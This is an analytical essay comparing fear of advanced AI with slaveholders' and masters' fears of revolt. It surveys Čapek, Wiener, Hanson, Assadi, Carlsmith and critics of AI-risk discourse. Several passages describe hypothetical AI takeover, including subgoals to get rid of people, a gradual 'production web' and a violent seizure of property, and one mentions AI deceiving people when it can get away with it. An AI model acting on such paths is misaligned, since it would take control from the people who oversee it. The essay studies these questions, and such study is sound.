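# Comparing fear of advanced AI with past fears of slaves, servants and other subordinates

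## What is being compared, and where the comparison came from

The fear of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Writers often compare it with the much older fear that slaveholders, employers and rulers had of the people under them. People on both sides of the argument about AI risk use the comparison, either to dismiss the fear of AI or to defend it.

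*Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes*, a letter of April 1820, is a well-known statement of the older fear. Jefferson, a former US president who owned slaves, was writing about the national quarrel over slavery in Missouri. He compared slaveholders to people who have a "wolf by the ear" and can neither keep their hold nor safely let go. "Justice is in one scale," he wrote, "and self-preservation in the other." He said he would gladly give up his slaves if "a general emancipation and expatriation" could follow, meaning freedom and then removal from the country. Encyclopedia Virginia's note on the letter adds that he refused to endorse plans for ending slavery that did not resettle the freed people elsewhere. *Wolf by the ear (Quotation)* (Berkes, 2007) finds the image again in a letter of 1824 and traces it to the Roman biographer Suetonius, who attributed it to the emperor Tiberius.

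Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has described the present fear in rather similar language. He said in September 2026 that even if nobody sets out to misuse an AI system, it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, also reports his reason, which is that the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being. Hinton also used an animal image in a 2025 interview with CBS News, comparing humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who ought to worry unless very sure that the grown animal will not want to kill. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* records that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess".

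### The parts of the analogy

An argument from analogy uses a past situation, the source case, to draw conclusions about a present or future one, the target case. It depends on a mapping between features of the two cases. In the usual mapping here, the master corresponds to humanity, the subordinate to the AI, and the revolt to an AI takeover. One can extend the mapping by matching the laws and patrols that controlled slaves with the ownership, training and off switches that control AI systems.

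The comparison is inexact in several ways. Jefferson's wolf is already full-grown, and he feared both holding on to it and letting it go, whereas the owner of Hinton's tiger cub fears what a harmless animal will grow into. Jefferson also knew that the people he enslaved had a just claim to freedom, and Hinton's remarks include no equivalent. Adding one would require arguing that an AI system can be wronged, which is a large claim in its own right. The word "master" is also ambiguous, since the companies that own AI systems are a very small part of the humanity that a takeover would threaten.

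In October 2026, Hinton spoke of "alien beings" and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He did not compare AI to a slave in these remarks. Other people usually introduce that comparison when they interpret a fear like his.

People who make the comparison tend to confuse the question of whether prejudice, guilt or self-interest explains a fear with the question of whether the feared thing is likely to happen. For example, a shopkeeper might distrust a new assistant only because the assistant is a foreigner. That distrust is prejudiced, but the assistant may still be stealing, and the shopkeeper can find out by checking the money in the till.

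A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what causes people to hold it. Such arguments can be good ones. If prejudice would have produced the fear whether or not there was any danger, the fear by itself is no evidence of danger. But showing this does not provide evidence of safety or weaken any independent grounds for concern. Jefferson's insistence on sending freed people abroad is evidence about why he was afraid, but not about what those people would have done with their freedom. Likewise, a fear of AI could be prejudiced and still correct, or unprejudiced and carefully reasoned and still mistaken.

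### The machine as slave

The idea of the machine as a slave is much older than any fear of it. Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, classes slaves among the instruments of a household. Aristotle wrote that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, and that a slave is likewise a living possession. He then imagined tools that could do their own work, obeying or anticipating the will of others, like the self-moving statues and tripods of Greek legend. If shuttles wove by themselves, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He shows no sign of alarm at the idea of machines replacing slaves. He did expect trouble between masters and slaves where the relation rested on law and force rather than nature. Where it was natural, he thought, the two were friends with a common interest.

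Greek poets had imagined such machines even earlier. In the essay collection *AI Narratives*, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas argue that Homer's automata were artificial slaves, ranking above an oar and below a human. Leah Henrickson traces this theme through the book in her 2020 review on the site Resenha Crítica. She includes E. R. Truitt's chapter on medieval stories in which artificial servants spy and guard boundaries for the powerful.

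Fear became part of the comparison in the nineteenth century, along with the theory of evolution. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical study of ideas about self-reproducing machines, identifies an 1860 passage by Asa Gray as what may be the first published analogy between biological and technological evolution. Three years later Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a newspaper the letter now known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. In it, he proposed that people were creating their own successors. He argued that usefulness to humans had shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, and that the machines were gaining ground day by day.

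The slaves in Butler's letter are human, and there is no slave revolt. He wrote that more men every day are "bound down as slaves to tend" the machines. In his account, the machines have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and will probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they depend on human care to reproduce. They gain control through dependence, without violence. Butler ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. One footnote discusses the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the letter.

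George Eliot discussed the subject in 1879 in a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race", which the online post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints in full. An optimist named Trost tries to reassure the narrator that machines "are the slaves of our race" and need human tending: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator worries that this will stop being true, because machines may come to feed, repair and reproduce themselves. They would then displace humanity through natural selection, without hatred or consciousness.

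The story that most resembles a slave revolt is *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. According to the online introduction *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, it opened in Prague early the next year and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play (Čapek, 1921), an island factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter. Its director, Domin, hopes to free humanity from toil. The robots take over the world's work, governments turn them into soldiers, and people stop having children. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They cannot make more robots because Domin's wife, Helena, has burned the formula. At the end, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

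The characters disagree about why it happened, and Čapek does not settle the matter for them:

- Dr Gall, the head of research, blames himself. At Helena's urging he had made a few hundred robots more like people, and he believes that they learned to hate.
- Busman, the commercial director, works out that there was one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames sheer numbers, and the customers who kept ordering.
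- Alquist thinks the crime was to make robots in the first place.
- The robots themselves later tell Alquist that people gave them weapons, and that human history books taught them that to be like people one must dominate and murder.

These explanations call for different precautions. If Gall is right, the makers should keep robots unlike people, and if Busman is right, they should make fewer. Radius, who leads the revolt, fits more than one explanation, because he tells Helena that he wants no master and moments later that he wants to be the master of people. When Domin thinks the danger has passed, he plans a master's remedy, which is to build factories that will produce robots of different colours and languages and train them to hate one another.

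*R.U.R.* offers several explanations for the robots' revolt, and a person who cites it as a warning about oppressed machines has chosen one of them. Čapek said that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Kanta Dihal, in *AI Narratives*, similarly reads tales of AI uprising as reflections of older accounts of intelligent people used as tools. The play is very weak evidence about how real machines would behave, but it matters here because it shaped much of how people now picture a machine uprising.

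The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the image from fiction into science. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book about communication and control in society, he also considered factory work and expected the demand for purely repetitive labour to end abruptly. A decade later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered whether people could keep control of their machines. Under the heading "Man and Slave", he argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing less intelligent Roman masters. He concluded that as machines improve, the machine dominance Butler foresaw comes nearer.

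But most of Wiener's article is about a different danger, in which the machine does exactly what its makers told it to do. A factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than can be sold. A machine trained on war games wins by the games' scoring rules even though the country is lost. Wiener also stressed that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to turn it off. None of this requires the machine to resent its makers or want freedom, and the history of slavery is of little help in understanding it. In his example of the clever Greek slave, however, the danger does come from the subordinate's intelligence.

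Readers of *AI Doomerism in 1879* argued about whether the age of these worries counts against them. One commenter held that if people could state the core case for catastrophe in the nineteenth century, then technical facts about modern AI are probably not what convinces those who now think catastrophe likely. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci's designs for a flying machine do not show that the Wright brothers knew no aerodynamics, and that the opposite intuition, that tools always stay subservient, is just as old. Trost's speech supports the second point. The first commenter may well be right about what moves some believers, but that is again a question about the cause of the belief, and the danger still has to be judged on present evidence.

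### What "advanced AI" and "loss of control" mean

In this debate, "advanced AI" usually means systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people and can pursue a goal over a long period without step-by-step direction. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks in this way, for instance by writing and running programs. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer correct such systems or shut them down. Hinton's remark about subgoals describes one way this could happen. The general version of his idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals would all find power, resources and survival useful.

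People could lose control of AI gradually, without an uprising. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the concern about losing control from Butler and Čapek through Wiener to later computer scientists, then describes a gradual version. Companies automate their management because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no human input. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. Critch and Russell also draw a political comparison, to colonies that start out dependent on a home country and grow strong enough to revolt. But their production web story doesn't require a rebellion, so it fits the comparison between revolt and AI takeover badly and is closer to Butler's letter than to Čapek's play.

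The advanced AI in this comparison already partly exists. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work alone or in large teams. Their abilities remain uneven, and people still steer and check much of what they do.

People use the comparison between masters and the makers of AI for four main purposes, each drawing on a different part of the history.

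| Use of the comparison | What its users say about the source case | What they conclude about AI |
|---|---|---|
| To dismiss the fear | Masters feared their subordinates out of prejudice or guilt, and the fear was largely groundless | Fear of AI has similar causes and deserves little weight |
| To justify the fear | Some servants and soldiers did seize power from the people they served | Capable AI systems could do the same |
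| To argue for AI rights | Subordinates revolted because their masters held them down | People should give AI systems rights, for the sake of justice and of safety |
| To be rejected as a false likeness | Slaves and servants were human beings with human motives | Their history is a poor guide to AI, whether it alarms or reassures |

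## The view that fear of AI repeats old prejudice against outsiders

People who dismiss the fear of AI often call it prejudice. Humans have long engaged in othering, treating a group as dangerous because it is different and uniting against it. On this view, humans are now doing the same to machines. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an early instance from Business Insider. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

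Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the accusation of prejudice into an argument in his April 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which opposed calls to pause or stop AI research. Only the first step of the argument concerns prejudice. The later steps give reasons to expect AI to be fairly safe, and a reader can accept or reject them independently of the first.

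### Hanson's argument

Hanson argues that frightened people try to unite against the source of their fear by pointing out how different it is. Most people now say they disapprove of such othering when the target is a human group or even an animal species, he writes, but othering AI is becoming respectable. He attributes this partly to prejudice against the idea of a "metal mind" and partly to fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AI will be like. In a second essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette in August 2023, he added that evolution gave people an instinctive fear of strange and powerful rivals. So far, his argument casts doubt on the fear of AI by explaining where it comes from, but it leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

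Hanson then draws on economics to argue that people who treat a group as outsiders refuse to trade or negotiate with them as they would among themselves, because they expect a conflict or a chance to dominate. He thinks the last few centuries show that people usually do better by drawing enemies into their world through trade than by trying to control, destroy or isolate them.

Hanson presents his claim that domination is bad policy as a general lesson, without examples, and the historical cases are mixed. Guive Assadi defends a similar position in *The case for AI property rights* and discusses some hard cases. The Cherokee had made treaties with the US government and taken up the farming methods that Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's administration still stripped them of their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white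 settlers out. He thinks the decision greatly harmed Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. This supports Hanson's claim, but it is less reassuring for the weaker party. The Cherokee had integrated and lost their land anyway, and humans would be in their position if AI became the stronger party.

Hanson then argues that AI systems will not be very strange, because companies will design them "to think and act roughly like humans" so that they fit into jobs and social roles that humans created. Many firms will compete to supply them, customers will choose the ones that behave well, and the law will make firms pay for damage. He expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and usually to leave the rest of the world unharmed. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where outsiders might suffer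 more than the firm. He grants that AI systems may behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it, but he says that humans do this too and that the remedy is to test for it.

Much of this depends on AI arriving gradually enough for testing and competition to work. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and in August 2023 he still thought AI was decades from being able to replace people at most job tasks. Those timescales look much too long now that AI agents often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day. Hanson distinguishes fast change from change that arrives in a few big lumps, so he could still be right that progress comes in many small steps. But lawsuits and customer complaints take time, so they correct less when each generation of systems replaces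 the last within months.

### Why workers do not rob the retired

Hanson last considers a violent, "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AI systems and their allies seizes other people's property and most humans die. Any group that briefly commands most of the force could attempt something similar. For example, the working adults of a country could kill everyone who has retired and take their savings. Many people would say they don't because they care about the old and think murder is wrong. If so, AI systems without such feelings would be much more dangerous. Hanson replies that economists mostly explain this restraint in other ways. People obey the law because they fear punishment and social disapproval. Would-be robbers also have to fear that a first seizure, which is hard to organise, would make the next one easier, and that they could be its target.

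Hanson had used retirement as a comparison since 2009. In *Prefer Law To Values* he wrote that living among vastly more capable robots would be like choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer there and mostly needs the locals to respect property. He similarly suggested in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings and secure property rights could protect one's descendants among richer people with different values. The comparison is unusual in this debate because it casts AI as the workforce and humans as dependent retirees with savings, rather than as masters.

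Law, affection and self-interest all protect retired people. If workers robbed them, many of the victims would be the workers' own parents, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. It is therefore hard to learn from the safety of retired people what deterrence can do by itself, or how safe they would be without the affection.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, puts the problem in a form that one can write down. At first glance, a creature able to take someone's property will do so when

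V − C > P

where V is the value of the property, C is the cost of stealing it, and P is the value of whatever the owner would have produced with it. The writer had assumed that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but later moved some way towards Hanson. If humans no longer produce anything that AI wants, P is close to zero, and their safety depends on C.

Assadi argues that C would be very large. The property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because seizing its property would make everyone else wonder who was next, and stop working and investing. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), he gave the "war communism" of the early Soviet state as an example of what follows when people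 lose confidence in property. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, as he acknowledges in his essay, so the seizure of property can't fully explain these falls. The Bolsheviks also took land and factories from people who were producing things, so the example is a poor guide to what would happen if someone robbed people who produced nothing.

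Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, made a related objection. He argued that property rights are useful because they let those who do useful work coordinate and invest. AI systems could keep these rights for everyone who works and drop them for humans, and no working system would have reason to feel threatened. Assadi answered by imagining an economy of weak, middling and strong AI systems. The weak systems still have work, but better ones will one day make them obsolete, and they will then live on their savings, as the humans do. They therefore have a reason to oppose any rule that lets useful members of the economy dispose of those who are no longer useful.

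This reply is ingenious, but it depends on each system expecting to fall behind. Filan pointed out that engineers can inspect and alter an AI system far more easily than a human brain. If an AI could count on continual upgrades, it might never need to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. He also said he did not want to rely much on the example of human retirees, because people have norms about the elderly that AI may lack.

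Assadi says deterrence would fail if a single AI far outstripped everyone else, because it would have nobody to fear. Deterrence would also fail if AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly, since they would not need property rights to keep the peace, or if they agreed to respect only one another's property, which could leave humans out. He puts the chance of a runaway burst of software improvement, which could produce a single dominant AI, at 5% to 10%. His worst historical case is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British colonists met a small, technologically isolated population with no shared legal system and no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many of the Tasmanians and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He thinks this may have been a profitable total seizure of property. AI that developed within human firms and courts would be in a different position, but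 it would have to develop slowly enough to become part of them.

### The exception for slavery

Hanson makes one large exception to his reassurance, for AI systems that people enslave. In his April 2023 Quillette essay, he warned that such systems could cause "great death and destruction" if they revolted. He therefore advised against enslaving any AI "who could plausibly resent this".

He also thinks owners would lose little by freeing AI workers. Because AI is easy to copy, the supply of AI workers would grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. An owner who took all of a worker's wages would have very little left after paying for its upkeep. People could instead live well by owning land, shares and other things, and free workers might even be better motivated. In a milder revolution than the grabby one, the AI systems would take only ownership of themselves, and humans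 would lose little. On this account, the serious danger is that people will be too frightened to free AI and will cause the revolt they fear.

The exception makes the conclusion less reassuring, because companies already own the AI systems they train and sell. Whether that ownership amounts to the slavery Hanson warns against depends on whether the systems can resent it. He declines to speculate about when AI might change from a powerful tool into a conscious agent because he thinks the answer would make little difference to his analysis, but it matters considerably to whether companies are enslaving AI systems.

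### Outsiders or descendants

In his August "mind children" essay in Quillette, Hanson argues that even if fear of strangers is sometimes sensible, it does not apply to AI systems, because they are "literally our descendants". He says that most of what shapes human behaviour now passes between generations through culture rather than DNA, and that people are passing on to AI their habits of friendship, humour, law and markets. He therefore thinks it would be an evolutionary mistake to fight these descendants because they are strange. He compares people who would hold AI back to someone who wants to stop anybody leaving Earth, in case the people of space one day outnumber and kill the people of Earth. He says there is no rival side to be hostile to before any space people exist.

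*Why I am not a successionist* disputes the claim that AI is humanity's descendant. It accepts that humans evolved from something like chimps, then imagines chimps raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. This differs from chimps evolving into humans, even if the chimps taught the llamas everything they knew. Calling AI a descendant also does little to answer the fear of violence, since people can have good reason to fear a particular descendant.

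Hanson uses the idea of descent to ask why people fear changed machines so much more than changed humans. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, a blog post of April 2023, he assumed that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If so, he argued, people's human descendants will soon have values their ancestors would reject, with or without AI. When he asked why an AI's values were so much more worrying than those of future humans, people told him that future humans would still share far more of their values, but could say little about why. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes this as an attempt to place the fear of AI within a broader fear of the future.

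Hanson has continued to make this argument. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarised them as arguing that, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception, nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. He replied that this argument would "prove way too much", because any descendants changed by selection or training would be just as unpredictable, so people would have to prevent all large changes in their successors. He also doubted that an AI's training gives no information about what it will later want, and that people would lose all influence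 after an early point.

When a reader reposted the essay in January 2026, the discussion focused on the first of those doubts. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution builds rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new products can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning would not have predicted the peacock's tail, or chess and monasteries. Lieder's point weakens the claim that nothing can be predicted from training. But it would make AI safer only if developers could foresee the misfires that matter, and Grunewald's examples suggest that they would miss many.

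In another interview, with The Trajectory, Robin Hanson warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order. So he does not expect restraining AI alone to preserve today's culture.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson has noticed a real tension, since people who worry about AI do fear an uncontrolled other. He restates the charge roughly like this:

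1. People worried about AI risk fear future AI much more than future humans, because they think that AI is (a) more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and (b) more likely to have values that would produce a future worth almost nothing.
2. In fact, neither (a) nor (b) is true.
3. So the greater fear of AI is best understood as arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

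As Carlsmith says, the dispute depends on premise 2. If AI really is more likely than people's grandchildren to kill people, fearing it more is reasonable and there is no bias to explain. Premise 2 also only compares the two risks. It could be true because AI will be as safe as people now hope their grandchildren will be, or because the grandchildren will be as dangerous as people now fear AI will be. Hanson argues that both are partly true, and the second is not a reason to worry less.

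Even if premise 2 is granted, the conclusion does not yet follow, because a person who wrongly believes that AI is likely to kill everyone may have made an honest mistake about engineering. To call the fear partiality, Hanson has to show that partiality caused the mistake, and the vague answers he got are only modest evidence of that. Carlsmith offers some evidence against it. Committed believers in AI risk such as Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI, at least if it can be happy, and do not object to its mind running on silicon.

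Carlsmith first replies that some kinds of difference do warrant fear. Suppose you dislike murder and your neighbour Bob does not. If Bob gains a lot of power, you should be afraid of him. People have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, which is a good reason to check whether a difference is dangerous.

Liberal tolerance has always had conditions. When people condemn racism, they usually appeal to something that the groups share, such as common humanity or the ability to suffer. The same ethics relies on differences to explain why a person may eat an apple or own a laptop but may not own a slave. Anyone who wants to extend this protection to AI has to say which of these traits AI shares with humans and show that AI has it. The history of prejudice against humans can't settle whether it does, because both the prejudiced people and their targets were human.

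Carlsmith also thinks Hanson "moves too quickly" from the claim that companies will train AI for human jobs to the claim that it will have human-like values. A job constrains what a worker does at work, but a clerk who wants the wages and one who wants to rob the safe may both do excellent work for years. Carlsmith similarly objects that Hanson takes for granted that the legal and social incentives protecting humans will still work when AI systems hold most of the force. Assadi tries to fill this gap with the argument about obsolescence, but it holds only where there are many AI systems and none can be sure of remaining dominant. Hanson also doubts that AI systems would naturally form a single side against humans.

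On values, Carlsmith has since moved somewhat towards optimism, though by a different route from Hanson's. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still be safe, provided that it reliably refuses chances to go rogue. Image-recognition systems make errors that no human would make, and yet they can be reliable enough for real use. But he adds that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and that relying on such motives to restrain smarter-than-human AI "seems extremely dangerous". This is a reason to be wary of difference that has nothing to do with dislike. (Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic. In a later talk on the same subject, Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, said that he had written the essay before joining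 and was speaking only for himself.)

### Would the ancient Greeks have been right to fear us?

In an exchange about part (b) of the premises, which concerns values, Hanson points out that human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks did not try to make us more like them. If we are, perhaps we should not try to control the values of whoever comes after us.

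Carlsmith replies that our being glad the Greeks left our values alone proves very little. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with other values instead. If people by mistake filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad too. He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would be glad they did.

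One traditional answer is that the ancient Greeks would have accepted our values if they had heard our arguments. Perhaps a visitor from the present could have convinced Aristotle that nobody is a slave by nature. In that case Aristotle would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to prevent abolition. Hanson cannot give this answer, because he holds that competition, chance and economic change altered human values far more than reasoning did. If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing all our arguments. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be. But if Hanson is right, the Greeks had a good reason, by their own standards, to steer the future. So do we, because if we hold back as they did, we can expect a future that would horrify us too.

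Carlsmith would leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, rather than fix their present values in place. He still finds something uncomfortable in deciding what future minds will care about, and credits Hanson with seeing that this applies to humans as well as AI. But he rejects the word "brainwashing" for choices about who will exist. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create another, they haven't brainwashed anyone. He admits that current AI training is a less clear case, because it does not create a mind from scratch.

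The example also leaves out part (a), the danger of violence. We could not kill the Greeks or take their houses, whatever they would have thought of our values, because they had been dead for two thousand years. But people alive now may share the world with advanced AI. Hanson acknowledged in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* that if change is fast enough, people may overlap with more powerful descendants whose values conflict with theirs. He wrote that the older minds might hope to retire peacefully and live off their investments, but conceded that this was "far from assured".

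## The view that the fear is a ruling group's projection

Hanson's charge of othering applies to anyone who dislikes strangers. Other critics argue more narrowly that fear of AI belongs mainly to people who hold power over others, because they expect a stronger being to treat them as they have treated those below them. Psychologists call it projection when people attribute their own traits to someone else. Katherine Cross made the critics' argument in an essay on Elon Musk that Boing Boing excerpted: "When you routinely exploit others through capitalism, then you fear being exploited in turn."

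### Intelligence as a licence to rule

Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge traces the history of the idea. In *Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, he wrote that calling people intelligent has always also meant judging what they may do. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) starts with Plato, who proposed that a philosopher should rule the ideal state. A generation later, Aristotle defended the existing order by arguing that a person without reason is a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave says, Europeans cared more about piety and inherited right than about intelligence. Aristotle's argument became useful again in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted rulers chosen for talent and colonisers wanted to justify taking other people's land and enslaving them.

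Psychologists later tried to measure the supposed ranking. The US Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million people during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top. Brigham eventually admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in much stricter immigration laws.

Cave thinks this history helps explain the fear of intelligent machines. People taught that the cleverest are natural masters will expect a cleverer machine to become their master. He uses the same idea to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, were affluent white men. In his view, they have the most to lose because they have long justified their position by their intelligence, and a smarter machine would force them to give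 up either the position or the justification. He suggests that other people "might be less concerned", since self-declared superiors already oppress them.

This explains why someone might think a superintelligent machine was *entitled* to rule, but the usual fear is only that it would be *able* to. A person can reject every claim about natural masters and still expect to lose to a cleverer opponent. Cave himself notes that European technology was the means of colonial conquest as well as part of the excuse for it. The conquest happened even though the excuse was false.

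Cave has a partial answer, which is that people in the AI debate overrate intelligence. He disputes a claim made in 2014 by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and two other scientists that everything civilisation offers is a product of intelligence, and points out that intelligence tests do not measure leadership, charisma or wisdom. If those qualities matter more than the scientists supposed, a very intelligent machine would gain less power than they feared. But the history of prejudice can't settle how much power intelligence brings. Cave also says that the misuse of the concept of intelligence does not discredit the whole science of measuring it.

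### The colour of imaginary rebels

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) examined how people picture intelligent machines. They ran two Google image searches in April 2020, and most of the humanlike machines among the top results were white in colour, facial features or both. White actors also play the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and the robot Ava in *Ex Machina*.

The simplest explanation for AI being portrayed as white is that white designers and film-makers treat white as the default. Cave and Dihal think this doesn't fully explain it, because Western science fiction has often given dangerous aliens the features of other races, such as Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. They argue that white audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and so can only imagine being overtaken by a superior version of themselves. In a University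 of Cambridge article about the research, they pointed out that even in *Blade Runner*, which clearly draws on slave rebellion, the rebels are white.

Cave and Dihal's account suggests that the AI corresponds to the coloniser and humanity to the colonised, which fits awkwardly with the idea that the fear comes from guilt about slavery. Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* traces stories of robot revolt directly to nineteenth-century anxieties about reprisals by slaves. If that were the whole explanation, one would expect the robots to look like the people slaveholders feared. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, complains that film-makers have lost the connection with slavery altogether. He contrasts the dying android in *Blade Runner*, who talks of burning ships and lost memories, with the maimed slave in Voltaire's *Candide*, who tells two travellers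 that Europe's sugar depends on injuries like his.

Two searches and a list of famous films are thin evidence, and Cave and Dihal say that their interpretations need further investigation. They are also studying pictures, and an engineer who worries that a system will pursue a badly chosen goal may not be imagining a face.

Katz (2020), in *Artificial Whiteness*, argues more broadly that AI is a "technology of whiteness", a vague label that experts keep redefining to suit military and commercial interests. He shows how readily people in the field turn to slavery and empire for comparisons, though explaining fear is not his main purpose. He quotes Tegmark proposing that robots could replace the slaves who gave Athenian citizens their leisure, and comparing meetings between superintelligent civilisations with the European conquest of Africa and the Americas. In the Athenian example, though,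 Tegmark was describing a hope, so thinking of machines as slaves does not always make people afraid of them. Katz also treats the claim that computers rival human thought as a myth, a position that was easier to maintain in 2020 than it is now.

### Corporations as the model

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists who fear AI have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", modelled on the technology company. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang 2017) begins with Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang writes that this sounds absurd to most people, and suggests that technologists find it plausible because they are used to companies that pursue growth single-mindedly and ignore the damage.

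Chiang considers the more cynical theory that the warnings are meant to distract the public from what the companies are doing. If so, he says, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook ought to be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang therefore accepts that the fears are probably genuine. But Zuckerberg's complacency also counts against Chiang's own theory that running a ruthless technology company makes people afraid of ruthless machines. One exception does not disprove a tendency, but Chiang doesn't say how many people running such companies were afraid and how many were not.

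The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He argued that anyone who hunts for resemblances will find them. By Chiang's method, one could say that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up their universities' resources. Alexander also warned that such reasoning is dangerous in therapy. He gave the example of a patient who says her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she must secretly hate them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them.

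Alexander also objects that Chiang has the history wrong. The modern theory came from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was then living in Chicago. Philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. This is a good reply to Chiang, but it is weaker against Cave, because professors also owe their standing to a reputation for intelligence.

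Several readers told Alexander he had missed that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. One pointed out that the comparison is reassuring about AI only if capitalism is harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Their reading is fair for most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the fears do not "reflect a real threat", and that one could just as well imagine a superintelligence as a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in obscure theorems. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, since even the mathematician might want more computers.

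*My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, written from the political left, explains that people who worry about extinction mostly fear that humans will be in the way, not that AI will be malicious. It quotes Hawking's example of a person who builds a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. Cross describes the fear as an expectation of being exploited in turn, which fits this example badly because the builder has no use for the ants. Chiang's account fits better because the companies he describes are oblivious to the harm they do.

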